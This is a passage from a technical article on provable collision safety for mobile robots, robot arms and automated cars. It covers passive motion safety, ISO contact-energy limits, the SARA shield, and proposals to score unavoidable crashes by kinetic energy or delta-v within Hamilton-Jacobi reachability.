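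The growing circle makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because it requires one fixed plan that avoids every place the pedestrian might go, whereas V assumes a controller that responds to what the pedestrian actually does. In the suicidal pedestrian game, a fast car with a head start can escape forever, even though the circle eventually covers the whole plane. *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments* (Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi, 2012) cites earlier proofs that a robot can always avoid moving objects if it is faster by a large enough factor, or if they first appear far enough away. A car in traffic has neither advantage, and V is also negative for the surrounded car, so Fraichard's conclusion still holds there.

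The robots that guided museum visitors before 2007 met only some of the conditions. Rackham, in Toulouse, treated moving visitors as stationary objects. So did Minerva, Rhino and Robox, although their software allowed for their own braking. An automated wheelchair tested in the railway station at Ulm predicted how people would move, but ignored any collision beyond a fixed time horizon. None of these machines had noticeable collision problems. Fraichard suspects that this was only because people avoided them, and that there might have been collisions among blind people.

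### At rest before the contact

Fraichard's answer is "Better guarantee less than guarantee nothing." The lesser guarantee is *passive motion safety*, which means that if a collision happens, the robot is at rest when it happens. The term comes from *Towards Safe Vehicle Navigation in Dynamic Urban Scenarios* (Maček, Vasquez and colleagues, 2009).

Bouraine and colleagues define a *braking inevitable collision state* as one from which every possible braking manoeuvre leads to a collision before the robot has stopped. A robot that stays out of these states is passively safe. The forecast now only has to cover the time the robot needs to stop, and over a few seconds the growing circles are still small enough to leave some free space.

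The earlier example of a car driving at 20 m/s towards a rolling cart shows the difference. Over an unlimited horizon, V is negative from every starting distance, but the car is passively safe from any gap above 30 m, because the car stops before the cart can reach it. If the car starts braking at 40 m, it stops with 10 m to spare, and the cart can roll into it 5 seconds later at 2 m/s.

Bouraine and colleagues built this check into a planner called PassAvoid. At each time step, the planner computes where each of a set of possible controls would take the robot, whether the robot could hit anything on the way, and whether it could still brake to a stop from there. It may use any control that passes. With the cart 33 m away and a time step of 0.1 seconds, coasting shortens the gap to 30.8 m at worst, from which braking still works. Another step of coasting would leave 28.6 m, so the planner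 rejects it and the car has to brake.

The planner always has an acceptable control available, because it accepts a control only after finding a complete braking manoeuvre to follow it, and the start of that manoeuvre is among the controls it tries at the next step. A robot at rest is passively safe by definition, even if something is touching it, so a robot that starts from rest can remain passively safe indefinitely. The planner tests only some of the possible braking manoeuvres, nine in one simulated example, which can make it too cautious but never unsafe.

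The guarantee also covers objects the robot can't see. PassAvoid treats every point on the edge of the visible area as an object that might move towards the robot at top speed. It can ignore everything farther away, because a hidden object has to cross that edge first. This limits the robot's speed. A car that sees 50 m ahead and brakes at 8 m/s² may drive at about 17 m/s if hidden traffic can approach at 15 m/s, but only at about 11 m/s (40 km/h) if it can approach at 30 m/s.

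Bouraine and colleagues tested PassAvoid in simulation. *Passively Safe Partial Motion Planning for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views*, a later paper by Bouraine, Fraichard and colleagues, adds the same guarantee to a planner that has time to work out only part of the route. Fraichard writes that several autonomous vehicles have used passive motion safety. If everyone on the road were passively safe, there would be no collisions, since a collision needs at least one party to be moving.

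### A stopped car on a motorway

Passive safety limits the vehicle's own speed at contact but not the closing speed, so stopping can make a collision more severe. If an automated car stops in a motorway lane and another car hits it at 30 m/s, the guarantee has held. If the automated car had kept moving at 20 m/s, the closing speed would have been 10 m/s and the energy of the impact one ninth as large.

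Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, make the same objection. A passively safe robot may "go kamikaze and stop in unsafe places", where the other party can no longer avoid it. They use a theorem prover to prove that a robot can meet a stricter standard, *passive friendly safety*, which Maček and colleagues had proposed. This standard requires the robot to stop early enough that the other party also has time and room to avoid the collision. For a driver who approaches at 30 m/s, reacts in 1 second and brakes at 6 m/s², the robot must leave 105 m.

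Passive friendly safety is stricter than passive safety and needs more information. Passive safety assumes only a top speed for the other party, while passive friendly safety also assumes a minimum braking power and a maximum reaction time. RSS makes similar assumptions, and both guarantees fail if the driver behind reacts later than assumed, for example because they are looking at a phone.

Dense traffic is a problem even for the weaker standard. In the three-car example, the neighbours can reach the middle car long before it could stop from 20 m/s, so a planner like PassAvoid would never let a car enter that gap. Mitsch and colleagues partly solve this with *passive orientation safety*, which can make the robot responsible for obstacles in front and to the sides, and whoever is behind responsible for rear-end collisions. The planner can then ignore following traffic, but it must still account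 for the two neighbours.

### Contact limits for robot arms

A robot arm does not need to stop before it touches someone, because people can tolerate a light bump. The International Organization for Standardization published limits for such contact in its 2016 technical specification ISO/TS 15066. The specification describes four ways for people and robots to share a workspace, and only one, power and force limiting, accounts for physical contact.

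According to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026), one main source of the limits is a University of Mainz study that measured how much steady force and pressure first caused pain at 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults. For impacts shorter than half a second, the specification allows at least twice the steady force, except on the face and skull. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218-2, the safety standard for industrial robot installations, adopts the specification's contact limits unchanged in Annex M. It also applies the term "collaborative" only to a whole application, including the tool and the task, and no longer to a robot by itself.

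To turn a force limit into a speed limit, the specification models the contact as two masses with a spring between them. The arm has effective mass m<sub>R</sub>, the mass that the person feels at the point of contact. The body part has effective mass m<sub>H</sub>, and its tissue is a spring of stiffness k. The spring is most compressed when both masses move at the same speed. By then, the tissue has absorbed the kinetic energy that the two masses have lost, and this must stay within the energy E<sub>max</sub> at which the spring reaches the maximum force:

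$$\frac12\,\frac{m_R\,m_H}{m_R+m_H}\,v^2\;\le\;E_{\max}=\frac{F_{\max}^2}{2k}$$

Zanella and colleagues use the Franka Panda, a research arm with an effective mass of 5.5 kg by the specification's simple rule (half the moving mass plus any load). The standard gives a hand an effective mass of 0.6 kg and an energy limit of 0.49 J for a short impact. The combined mass in the formula is 0.54 kg, so the arm may touch the hand at up to 1.35 m/s. At that speed the arm carries 5 J, but the hand absorbs a tenth of it because it moves out of the way.

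When a hand is trapped against a table top, m<sub>H</sub> is in effect infinite, so the combined mass rises to 5.5 kg and the permitted speed drops to 0.42 m/s. If the lower force limit for steady contact also applies, the permitted speed drops to 0.21 m/s. Zanella and colleagues criticise the specification for lowering that force limit without changing the masses in the formula, which may underestimate the risk to a trapped hand.

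This uncertainty means the robot arm has to move much more slowly. If the system doesn't track people, the speed limit has to allow for the arm trapping a person's face, the most sensitive part of the body. For the same robot arm, Zanella and colleagues put that limit at about 0.10 m/s. They calculate that a robot arm could move more than ten times as fast if the system could rule out trapping and any contact except with a person's arm or torso.

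### Telling a trapped hand from a free one

In *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024) developed a safety layer called SARA shield that makes this distinction while the arm is moving. A motion-capture system measures where the person is. About 167 times a second, the shield takes the next short piece of the planned movement, adds a braking manoeuvre along the same path, and checks the whole sequence. If the check fails, the arm carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed. PassAvoid uses the same reasoning with a different definition of a safe contact.

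The shield first computes all the space that each part of the arm may occupy and all the space that each part of the person's body may reach at up to 1.6 m/s, allowing for measurement errors and delays. If the two don't overlap, no contact is possible and the arm can move at full speed.

If they do overlap, the shield checks whether the arm could trap the person against a fixed surface or between two of its own segments. It rules this out if the person cannot reach the surface, if the space between arm and surface is wider than the body part, or if every point on that segment of the arm is moving away from the surface. Checking only the nearest point would not be enough, because an arm can swing one end away from a table while the other end comes down on it. Finally, the shield compares the arm's kinetic energy with the limit for that body part, tool shape and type of contact:

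| Body part | Blunt tool, trapped or free | Edged tool, trapped | Edged tool, free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 0.49 J | 0.02 J | 0.375 J |
| Lower arm | 1.3 J | 0.02 J | 0.375 J |
| Chest | 1.6 J | 0.02 J | 0.2 J |
| Face | 0.11 J | 0.02 J | 0.11 J |

The limits for blunt contact come from the ISO standard. Those for edged tools come mostly from laboratory experiments on animal dewclaws, and Thumm and colleagues assume that human skin behaves similarly.

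Because SARA shield counts all of the arm's kinetic energy, it is stricter than the ISO formula for a free hand. With a blunt tool, a 5.5 kg arm would have to slow to 0.42 m/s, while the formula allows 1.35 m/s. For a trapped face, it is more lenient than Zanella and colleagues, whose limit of 0.10 m/s corresponds to about 0.03 J. The shield limits only the initial impact. A separate reaction releases a trapped person, and in the tests a force sensor triggered it within a tenth of a second.

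To measure how much the shield slows the work, Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, next to a stationary arm. They then simulated how far the arm would have got through its own movements under different safety rules:

| Safety rule | Share of movement completed, blunt tool | Provably safe under the study's assumptions |
|---|---|---|
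| Stop whenever anyone is within 1.17 m of the base | 6.8% | Yes |
| Never move faster than 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | No |
| Stop at the last moment before contact is possible | 59.2% | Yes |
| Limit speed by effective mass, for a person standing still | 83.4% | No |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as trapping | 82.3% | Yes |
| SARA shield | 92.6% | Yes |

On the real arm, the shield completed 93.7% of the movement, compared with 55.9% for stopping at the last moment. Allowing harmless contact therefore recovered most of the time the arm would otherwise have spent waiting. The trapping check's contribution is less clear, because it raised the simulated result by ten points even with a blunt tool, and the published limits for blunt contact are the same whether or not the person is trapped.

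In the safety tests, the group drove the arm against a force gauge that imitates the stiffness of different body parts. They took five measurements for each combination of four tool shapes and five body parts, and none of the 100 exceeded its limit. To test free contact, they had the arm strike a pendulum of between 1.1 and 6.1 kg and used the height of the swing to determine how much energy the pendulum had received. This energy also stayed below the limit every time. But the pendulum may have received only part of the arm's kinetic energy, so the test confirms only that the arm transferred an acceptable amount, not that its own kinetic energy was as low as the shield calculated.

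Like passive safety, the guarantee does not cover a person who makes the contact harder by moving into the arm. Thumm and colleagues assume that this does not happen. By the ISO formula, a hand that swings at 1.6 m/s into a stationary 5.5 kg arm absorbs about 0.7 J, which is above the limit of 0.49 J even though the controller cannot slow the arm any further.

Later work has applied and refined these limits. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) uses them to check a factory robot, whose energy peaked at 0.295 J, below the limit for the hand. The check left out the face because the robot works below head height. To meet the limit for the face too, the robot would have to slow to about 43% of its normal speed near people instead of 70%. *Safe and Effective Physical Human-Robot Interaction via Directional Kinetic Energy Limitation* (2026) restricts only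 motion towards a possible contact, so an arm can still pass quickly alongside a person.

### Why this is harder for a car

Passive safety and SARA shield both recover a strict guarantee by shrinking the collision set. PassAvoid includes only contacts in which the robot is still moving, and SARA shield includes only those in which the arm has too much energy. A stopped machine is therefore outside the collision set whatever anyone else does. This means the controller always has a safe state to aim for, and it needs a forecast only until the machine stops.

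This works only if the machine can stop safely, and not every machine can. A fixed arm can switch off its motors, but a walking robot that does so falls over, as *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) points out. Thumm and colleagues want to extend their method to humanoid robots, where they will face this problem. A car stays upright when it stops, but in a motorway lane other vehicles can still hit it, and their motion adds energy to the collision. A person's hand at a workbench adds little, because it moves at 1.6 m/s at most.

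A car's mass and speed make a fixed limit even harder to meet. By Zanella and colleagues' figures, the 5.5 kg arm can touch a standing person's thigh at about 0.86 m/s without exceeding the limit. By the same formula, a 1.5-tonne car would have to slow to 0.23 m/s, less than 1 km/h. At 50 km/h, the energy would be about 3,600 times the limit. An arm can also slow down within a fraction of a second, which a car at speed cannot do.

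A regulator could choose a looser limit for cars that allows pain but no lasting injury. Zanella and colleagues warn that there is little accurate data on mild injuries, because most estimates come from dead bodies, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents. Without a fixed limit, a car's planner can still make a crash as mild as possible, but nobody can guarantee that it will be harmless.

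## Kinetic energy in place of distance: the proposal to treat negative values as a cost

A controller that aims for the mildest crash available needs a value function that ranks crashes by severity. Leung and colleagues proposed one after the X1 trials, in which V fell to about −0.3 m.

### What the Stanford papers propose

X1's boundary function depends only on the relative position and heading of the two cars, so −0.3 m means 30 cm of overlap at any speed. If X1, which weighs 1,964 kg, and another car of the same weight drift together sideways at 0.5 m/s, about 0.1 kJ of energy is available to deform them. If X1 runs at 8 m/s into a car of that weight stopped across its lane, 31 kJ is available. Either crash can reach 30 cm of overlap in the model.

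Leung and colleagues expect that absolute safety will often be impossible when there are several other cars, or a concrete barrier beside the road. They suggest then using V inside the backward reachable tube as a cost, so that the controller compares those states and chooses the least bad instead of treating them all as forbidden. They would score states in collision by negative kinetic energy, or by another measure of severity that depends on the cars' speeds. They expect this to favor slower collisions, or "glancing blows" in which the two cars have similar speeds and directions.

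The change needs no extra state variables, because the seven in X1 already include both cars' speeds. Engineers would replace the boundary function and recompute V on the same grid. For traffic with several cars, the 2018 paper suggests taking the lowest of the pairwise values. The journal version repeats the main idea, and both papers leave it for future work.

### Braking, and a choice between braking and swerving

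For a car that can only brake in a straight line, the new score changes nothing. The car of mass m that approaches a wall with a negative V hits it at a speed of √(2a|V|), so its energy at impact is

$$E=\tfrac12\,m\,(v^2-2ad)=m\,a\,|V|$$

For a 1,500 kg vehicle braking at 8 m/s² with V = −5 m, the kinetic energy is 60 kJ, and each extra metre of overlap adds 12 kJ. Distance and kinetic energy rank every state in the same order as long as the mass and grip stay the same, and full braking is the best action under both.

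The scores can disagree when the car has a choice. Suppose it is travelling at 20 m/s, 24.5 m from a large stationary obstacle. Under full braking it needs 25 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at low speed. If it swerves instead, it clips a corner of the obstacle with 30 cm of overlap, still moving at almost 20 m/s because the tyres have used their grip for turning.

| Manoeuvre | Score by distance | Speed at contact | Score by kinetic energy |
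|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | −0.5 m | 2.8 m/s | −6 kJ |
| Swerve and clip | −0.3 m | almost 20 m/s | down to −300 kJ |

A controller that uses distance as its safety value swerves, because swerving has a value of −0.3 and braking has a value of −0.5. If it uses kinetic energy instead, it brakes and hits the obstacle at about 10 km/h.

The 300 kJ is an upper limit, because a car that clips a corner may lose only part of its energy in the contact. Braking is still the milder option unless the clip absorbs less than 2% of the car's energy. The car also has to lose the rest of its energy somewhere, perhaps against the next obstacle.

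### Whose kinetic energy

The phrase "negative kinetic energy" doesn't specify which energy to count. The simplest reading is the automated car's own, ½mv², measured relative to the road. This gives absurd results in moving traffic. A 1500 kg car travelling at 30 m/s has 675 kJ when it brushes another going the same way at 28 m/s, but only 75 kJ in a head-on crash where both cars are travelling at 10 m/s.

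The energy available to deform the vehicles depends on their motion relative to each other. For masses m₁ and m₂ and a closing speed v<sub>c</sub>, it is at most

$$E_{\text{rel}}=\frac12\,\frac{m_1m_2}{m_1+m_2}\,v_c^2$$

which is the formula that the robot-arm standard uses for a free hand. For two 1,500 kg cars the combined mass is 750 kg, so the brush comes to 1.5 kJ and the head-on crash to 150 kJ. Only this version produces the glancing blows that Leung and colleagues describe, because a glancing blow between two fast cars scores terribly on own energy.

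Using the car's own kinetic energy as the cost also rewards braking when the car is about to be hit from behind, even though braking makes the crash worse. Suppose an automated car is travelling at 20 m/s and the car behind it is travelling at 30 m/s. If the automated car brakes to 10 m/s, its own energy falls from 300 to 75 kJ, which lowers the cost. But the energy of relative motion quadruples, from 37.5 to 150 kJ, so the crash is more severe. Passive motion safety has the same weakness.

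### Change of speed and the place of impact

Crash researchers more often use *delta-v*, the change in a vehicle's velocity during the collision. In *Imminent Collision Mitigation with Reinforcement Learning and Vision*, Porav and Newman (2019) say it has been the traditional measure of crash severity since the 1970s. They cite a comparison in which two other measures, one based on the vehicle's acceleration and the other on the speed at which an occupant strikes the interior, did not predict injuries significantly better than delta-v.

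If two vehicles stay together after the impact, the delta-v of the first is v<sub>c</sub>·m₂/(m₁ + m₂). The table assumes this, with 1,500 kg cars and a 75 kg pedestrian:

| Crash | Automated car's own energy | Energy of relative motion | Delta-v of the automated car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brushes a car at 28 m/s while travelling at 30 m/s | 675 kJ | 1.5 kJ | 1 m/s |
| Head-on, both cars at 10 m/s | 75 kJ | 150 kJ | 10 m/s |
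| Stationary, hit from behind at 20 m/s | 0 kJ | 150 kJ | 10 m/s |
| Hits a solid wall at 10 m/s | 75 kJ | 75 kJ | 10 m/s |
| Hits a standing pedestrian at 10 m/s | 75 kJ | 3.6 kJ | 0.5 m/s |

The head-on crash has twice the energy of the wall crash, but two cars share it, and the occupants go through the same change of speed in both crashes. Delta-v measures that change, unlike total energy.

The pedestrian case shows a more serious limit of using energy as a score. Hitting a person at 10 m/s involves 3.6 kJ, less than the 6 kJ when the car brakes into the obstacle at walking-to-jogging pace. A controller that minimised energy alone would hit the pedestrian. The car's own delta-v is even more misleading, because the car hardly slows down while the pedestrian's speed changes by 9.5 m/s. A usable severity function therefore has to account for who is hit as well as the physics of the impact.

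A severity cost may also need to account for where the vehicles touch. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) covers each vehicle with overlapping circles for its front, middle and rear. Each pair of circles, one from each vehicle, has its own severity function, which depends on both speeds and the angle between the vehicles. Three circles per vehicle give nine functions, so a front-to-side impact can be scored as more severe than a front-to-rear one at the same speeds. When several pairs overlap, the method averages their scores. The worked implementation uses a kinetic-energy model for severity and runs fast enough for a planner to use while driving.

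Shang and Eskandarian (2022), in *Emergency Collision Avoidance and Mitigation*, score a crash only by where the car is hit. They point out that reachability controllers do nothing to soften a collision once the car has left the safe set. Cars carry 1.5 people on average, so their controller is designed to move an unavoidable impact to a part of the car where nobody is sitting. It treats the outlines of the vehicles and the edges of the road as lines of electric charge that repel each other, and it places an extra charge at the driver's seat to penalize threats to that spot more heavily.

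They ran 192 simulated cases in eight scenarios. The controller's success rate was 20% higher than that of a reachability controller that handled obstacles separately, and the extra cost reduced collisions at the protected place by 43%. But the cost depends on position, not speed, and becomes infinite as soon as two outlines cross. It is therefore the same for a slow crash as for a fast one, whereas the Stanford proposal is meant to distinguish them.

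### Metres outside, joules inside

If engineers score only the collision states by energy, V is in metres when the car can avoid a collision and in joules when it cannot. The mixed units do not affect the ranking, because every negative number is below every positive one whatever the units. They do cause problems when a controller uses the slopes of V, as X1's does.

X1's optimiser adds a penalty of 500 for each metre per second by which it lets V fall. For a car of X1's mass that brakes at 8 m/s², one metre of overlap corresponds to 15.7 kJ. If the weight stayed at 500, the car's behaviour in an emergency would depend on the unit chosen for energy. At the moment V turned negative, the constraint would become almost 16,000 times as strict with V in joules, but only about 1/64 as strict with V in megajoules.

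Dividing the energy by the car's mass and its maximum braking converts it back into a length, the overlap that would correspond to the same energy in straight-line braking. On this scale, X1's impact with a car stopped across its lane scores −2 m, while the gentle sideways drift scores between −1 cm and 0, although the overlap is 30 cm in both cases.

### The jump at first contact

Using kinetic energy in place of distance makes the value jump when two cars touch. Distance passes smoothly through zero at that moment, but a car that makes contact at 20 m/s has its full 300 kJ from the first instant.

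In the braking example, V still has no jump, even though the boundary function does. A car that barely fails to stop reaches the wall very slowly, so with 10 cm too little room it hits with 1.2 kJ. But a car that steers past a corner at 20 m/s with 1 cm to spare has a V of +1 cm. If it starts 2 cm further towards that side, it may hit the corner with up to 300 kJ. If there is no time to brake instead, V drops from a small positive number to a very large negative one between two neighbouring states.

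Grid solvers and the theory behind them assume a V without such jumps. A grid like X1's, with points 80 cm apart sideways, would spread the drop over most of a metre, so the controller would use moderate values where the true ones are either harmless or severe. Modelling errors also matter more, because the steering delay that turned V slightly negative on X1 could turn a narrow miss into a 300 kJ impact.

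Mballo, Lee and Tomlin (2025) solve a similar problem in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Framework with Soft Constraints for Safety-Critical Systems*. Their method measures how long a system exceeds a limit, using a clock that runs at full speed outside the limit and stops inside it. This abrupt change in speed makes the value function discontinuous, so they instead increase the clock's speed linearly from zero to one over a small distance ε beyond the limit. They prove that the resulting value function is continuous and approaches the true one as ε shrinks.

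The same repair for crashes would multiply the energy by a factor that grows with the overlap:

$$l(x)=-E(x)\,\min\!\Big(1,\;\frac{\text{overlap}}{\varepsilon}\Big)\quad\text{in collision}$$

With ε = 10 cm, a clip of 3 cm at 20 m/s would score −90 kJ instead of −300 kJ, so the ramp understates the severity of shallow, fast contacts. Mballo and colleagues, who face the same kind of error in their problem, calculate a bound on it and count a state as safe only if V exceeds zero by at least that bound. An engineer could also start the ramp 10 cm before contact, which would be more cautious but would count some near misses as crashes.

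### The first contact or the worst moment

Because V is the lowest score along a trajectory, a trajectory that enters the collision set still counts as negative after it leaves, as *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online* (2022) points out for distance. This suits an engineer who treats any contact as failure. When the score is energy, the minimum also includes the time after contact, when the modelled cars pass through each other.

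Suppose a car is standing in a queue and another rolls into it from behind at 2 m/s. The real impact has a kinetic energy of 1.5 kJ. In the model, however, the second car can pass through the first while accelerating at 3 m/s². If both cars are 4.5 m long, the second travels 9 m before they separate, by which time it has reached 7.6 m/s. The worst value during this physically impossible manoeuvre is −22 kJ.

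Engineers can avoid this by ending the calculation at the first contact. If s<sub>c</sub> is the time of that contact, a trajectory then scores

$$J=\begin{cases}-E(x(s_c)) & \text{if the vehicles touch}\\[2pt] \min_s\, l(x(s)) & \text{if they never touch}\end{cases}$$

and V is the best J that the controller can secure against the worst behaviour of the other driver. In the equation for V, the score at first contact becomes a fixed boundary value, and the solver works only on the states outside the collision set.

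This rule also has a loophole. A car facing a 150 kJ head-on crash could deliberately brush the car beside it in a 1.5 kJ collision, because the calculation stops at the first impact and would not count the head-on crash. The rule also ignores secondary collisions, such as when a light knock at motorway speed sends a car into the barrier. A complete solution would have to model how the vehicles move after an impact and add up the harm from each impact. That would require more variables and a much better crash model than any of the grid calculations described so far use.

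### An opponent who wants the most violent crash

Changing the score from distance to energy also changes what the worst-case opponent tries to do. With distance, the opponent tries to produce the deepest overlap, which is limited by the size of the cars. An opponent scored on energy tries to cause the most violent crash. A driver who could touch the automated car now at 2 m/s can cause a more severe crash by falling back, gaining speed and returning at 15 m/s. The value therefore depends heavily on how much time the opponent has in the calculation and on the top speed the engineer assumes.

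Suppose an automated car and an oncoming car, each weighing 1,500 kg and each travelling at 25 m/s, approach each other in neighbouring lanes of an ordinary two-way road. If the oncoming driver swerves at the last moment, the collision energy is 940 kJ, and the automated car may have no way to avoid the crash. It could instead steer into a parked car at 10 m/s, with a collision energy of 37.5 kJ. A controller that simply maximised V would choose the parked car, because it compares a certain crash with the worst possible one and ignores how rarely drivers swerve into oncoming traffic.

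The most serious objection to using V as a cost seems to be that it leaves out probability. The size of a negative V is the damage predicted if a certain condition holds. This is useful as a warning, but it is far too high to weigh against other harms unless it is multiplied by the probability of that condition. In the example, hitting the parked car reduces the expected energy only if the oncoming driver would otherwise cause the head-on crash more than 4% of the time.

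Tolksdorf and colleagues define risk as severity averaged over everything the other vehicle might be doing, weighted by probability. The result no longer guarantees anything and is only as good as the probabilities. X1's architecture could allow a compromise in which the planner weights severity by probability and the safety controller uses an energy-based V only once V has fallen to the buffer. But on a narrow two-way road, V might be below the buffer much of the time.

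### The zero level and a tolerated energy

The proposal does not make more states safe. V is negative in the same states as before, apart from borderline cases, as long as every contact at a positive closing speed has a negative score. A surrounded car is still in the tube, and so is a car moving at 20 m/s toward a wall 24.5 m away.

Negative values, though, become meaningful. Since V does not decrease under the optimal control, a car at −6 kJ can limit the crash to 6 kJ, provided that the model is right and the other driver stays within the assumed limits. With distance, the equivalent guarantee was that the overlap would not exceed half a metre.

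An engineer can turn any of these levels into a new zero. If E<sub>tol</sub> is the energy that a contact may have, the score in collision becomes

$$l(x)=E_{\text{tol}}-E(x)$$

A contact below the tolerated energy now scores above zero, so it is no longer in the collision set. A positive V is again a strict guarantee that no contact will exceed E<sub>tol</sub>. SARA shield takes the same step for a robot arm.

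How much this helps depends on the situation. For a car braking towards a wall from 20 m/s, a tolerance of 6 kJ shortens the required gap only from 25 to 24.5 m. Shortening it to 20 m takes a tolerance of 60 kJ, which allows an impact at 32 km/h.

The boxed-in car gains much more. Its neighbours, 1 m away on each side, could move sideways at no more than 1 m/s. If the middle car holds its position, each hits it with just under 0.4 kJ. With a tolerance of 1 kJ for each contact, the position counts as safe over any horizon, although no controller can prevent the contact. The lowest pairwise value, which the 2018 paper suggests for such traffic, would show neither the unavoidable contact nor its low severity, since it stays at +1 m. The result also depends on what happens after the contact, since even a light side contact at motorway speed can throw a car off course.

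Mballo and colleagues do the same subtraction with time instead of energy. They divide a system's limits into hard ones, which it must never exceed, and soft ones, which it may exceed for at most Q seconds in total. They subtract Q from the total time in violation, and the sign of the result again shows whether the system is guaranteed to meet these requirements under the worst disturbance. Setting Q to zero gives the ordinary safe set, and increasing Q never removes a state from the set.

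They also work out the smallest budget that is sufficient from each state. For crashes, the equivalent is the smallest energy tolerance that would make a state safe, which is the absolute value of the original negative V. Energy is easier to handle in one respect, because a time budget needs an extra state variable to record how much is left, while the energy at first contact depends only on the state at that moment.

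An earlier version of the idea appears in *Computation of Reachable Sets Based on Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Equation with Running Cost Function* (2021). The paper defines the set of states from which a system can reach a target before a running cost exceeds a chosen limit. If the cost rises by one unit per second, the limit is a time horizon and the set is an ordinary reachable set.

Neither paper deals with crashes. The soft limits Mballo and colleagues consider include a battery's recommended charge and passenger comfort, where a short violation causes wear or expense. They test the method in simulation on a simple landing and on the emergency descent of an aircraft whose engine has failed, both in wind. The mathematics would allow a collision to be treated as a soft constraint, but someone would still have to decide how much impact is acceptable.

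### Severity as a cost in machine learning

Nobody seems to have published a full test of the Stanford proposal. Such a test would compute V from the energy of the collision, use it in a car that could not avoid every crash, and compare the resulting crashes with those under a distance-based V. Several groups have tried parts of it, mostly with reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards and penalties over many simulated drives.

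The usual collision penalty in this field does not depend on severity. According to *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the simplest safety reward is a fixed negative number for any collision and zero otherwise. The review suggests adding the car's speed at impact. With a fixed penalty, braking does not improve the reward if the software predicts a crash whether or not the car brakes.

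Porav and Newman come closest to testing whether a severity score helps, though they don't use reachability. In a driving simulator, they trained two versions of the same software to steer and brake during the last 0.25 to 1.5 seconds before a collision, at impact speeds between 1 and 30 m/s. The other road users could not take evasive action. One version lost one point for every person involved in a crash, while the other lost points according to the estimated risk of injury, based on delta-v for people in cars and on impact speed for pedestrians.

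Both versions did better than braking in a straight line, and the one trained on injury risk did best. Porav and Newman report collision rates up to 60% lower than with straight-line braking. The comparison between the two versions somewhat favours the injury-trained one, because they judged both by the injury formulas that only it had trained on. Still, the result supports the idea that software that can distinguish a mild crash from a severe one will learn to drive differently.

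Other researchers have combined graded penalties with V itself. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (2024) uses recorded data to learn which states are still safe, and sets the software's objective accordingly. If V shows that the software can still stay within the limits, the objective is to perform the task within them; otherwise, it is to keep the coming violation as small as possible. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) uses the same division.

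This is very close to what Leung and colleagues intended for the inside of the tube. But the 2026 method leaves out the opponent and calculates the worst violation along the software's own best course. It also works with any measure of violation, so whether it favors mild crashes depends on the score the engineer supplies.

Noronha and Oh (2026), in *Interacting safely with cyclists using Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and reinforcement learning*, use V as a graded reward for a car that overtakes cyclists. They completed the work in 2020. V is based on the distance to a circle of 1 m around the cyclist, and the software trades it off against the time the manoeuvre takes. They tested it on 60 encounters from recorded traffic in Michigan:

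| Driver | Share of states inside the tube | Total time for the 60 encounters | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 39.0% | 253 s | 0 |
| Earlier learning method based on V | 36.8% | 199 s | 0 |
| Noronha and Oh | 31.6% | 233 s | 0 |

The software spent less time in unsafe states than the human drivers and still finished sooner. Because nobody crashed, the test cannot show whether the graded reward would have made a crash less severe.

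### Emergency avoidance on a slippery road

The most developed use of a graded V in a real car is in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* by Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (June 2026). The group learned V from recordings of more than 300 avoidance runs by five professional drivers in a production car. The boundary function combines the distance to the obstacle with a measure of how close the car is to skidding, so either a crash or a loss of control can make V negative.

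While the software trains, each state adds a cost of

$$c=\min\!\Big(1,\;\max\!\big(0,\,-V/\varepsilon_V\big)\Big)$$

with the sign converted so that a negative V is unsafe. The cost is zero in safe states, grows in proportion as V falls below zero, and stays at one from −ε<sub>V</sub> downwards. Jiang and colleagues chose it because a simple yes-or-no cost would throw away the difference between slight and severe violations. The upper limit throws away part of that difference too, since all violations deeper than ε<sub>V</sub> cost the same. The depth also measures overlap and instability, and not energy.

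In simulation, the car had to steer around a stationary obstacle on a surface with about a third of the grip of dry asphalt and then return to its lane. The group trained three versions, each with ten random starting points. The full method used V and an improved rule for adjusting the weight of the safety cost during training. One alternative replaced V with the current score, and the other kept V but used a simpler adjustment rule.

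| Version | Runs without a collision | Runs that reached the goal | Lowest V, averaged over the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100% | 100% | +0.019 |
| Present score instead of V | 100% | 70% | +0.001 |
| V with simpler adjustment | 100% | 90% | +0.017 |

Looking ahead helped the car complete the manoeuvre. In the 30% of runs where the version without V failed, the car avoided the obstacle but then left the road, turned too far or otherwise missed the target.

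The group then compared the full method with a conventional planner in the real car, at about 15 m/s and with electronic stability control off. The learned controller's largest steering angle was 5.0°, compared with 11.3° for the planner. Its peak sideways speed was 0.67 m/s, and the planner's was 1.24 m/s. The lowest V was +0.031 with the learned controller and +0.022 with the planner. These figures come from a single comparison on a surface that was not perfectly uniform.

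V stayed positive in both real drives, and no simulated run ended in a collision. The graded part of the cost may have shaped the training, but the tests never required a choice between two crashes. The software also couldn't choose between braking and swerving, because it controlled only the steering while a separate system held the speed. At 15 m/s on that surface, a car needs about 38 m to stop, and the simulated obstacle left roughly 35 m of clear road. A car that braked would have hit the obstacle at about 4 m/s, while one that swerved risked clipping it or skidding at nearly full speed. To test the Stanford proposal, the group would have to let the software control the brakes as well and move the obstacle close enough that steering sometimes fails to avoid it.

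## Planners that choose the least severe crash, and whose harm they count

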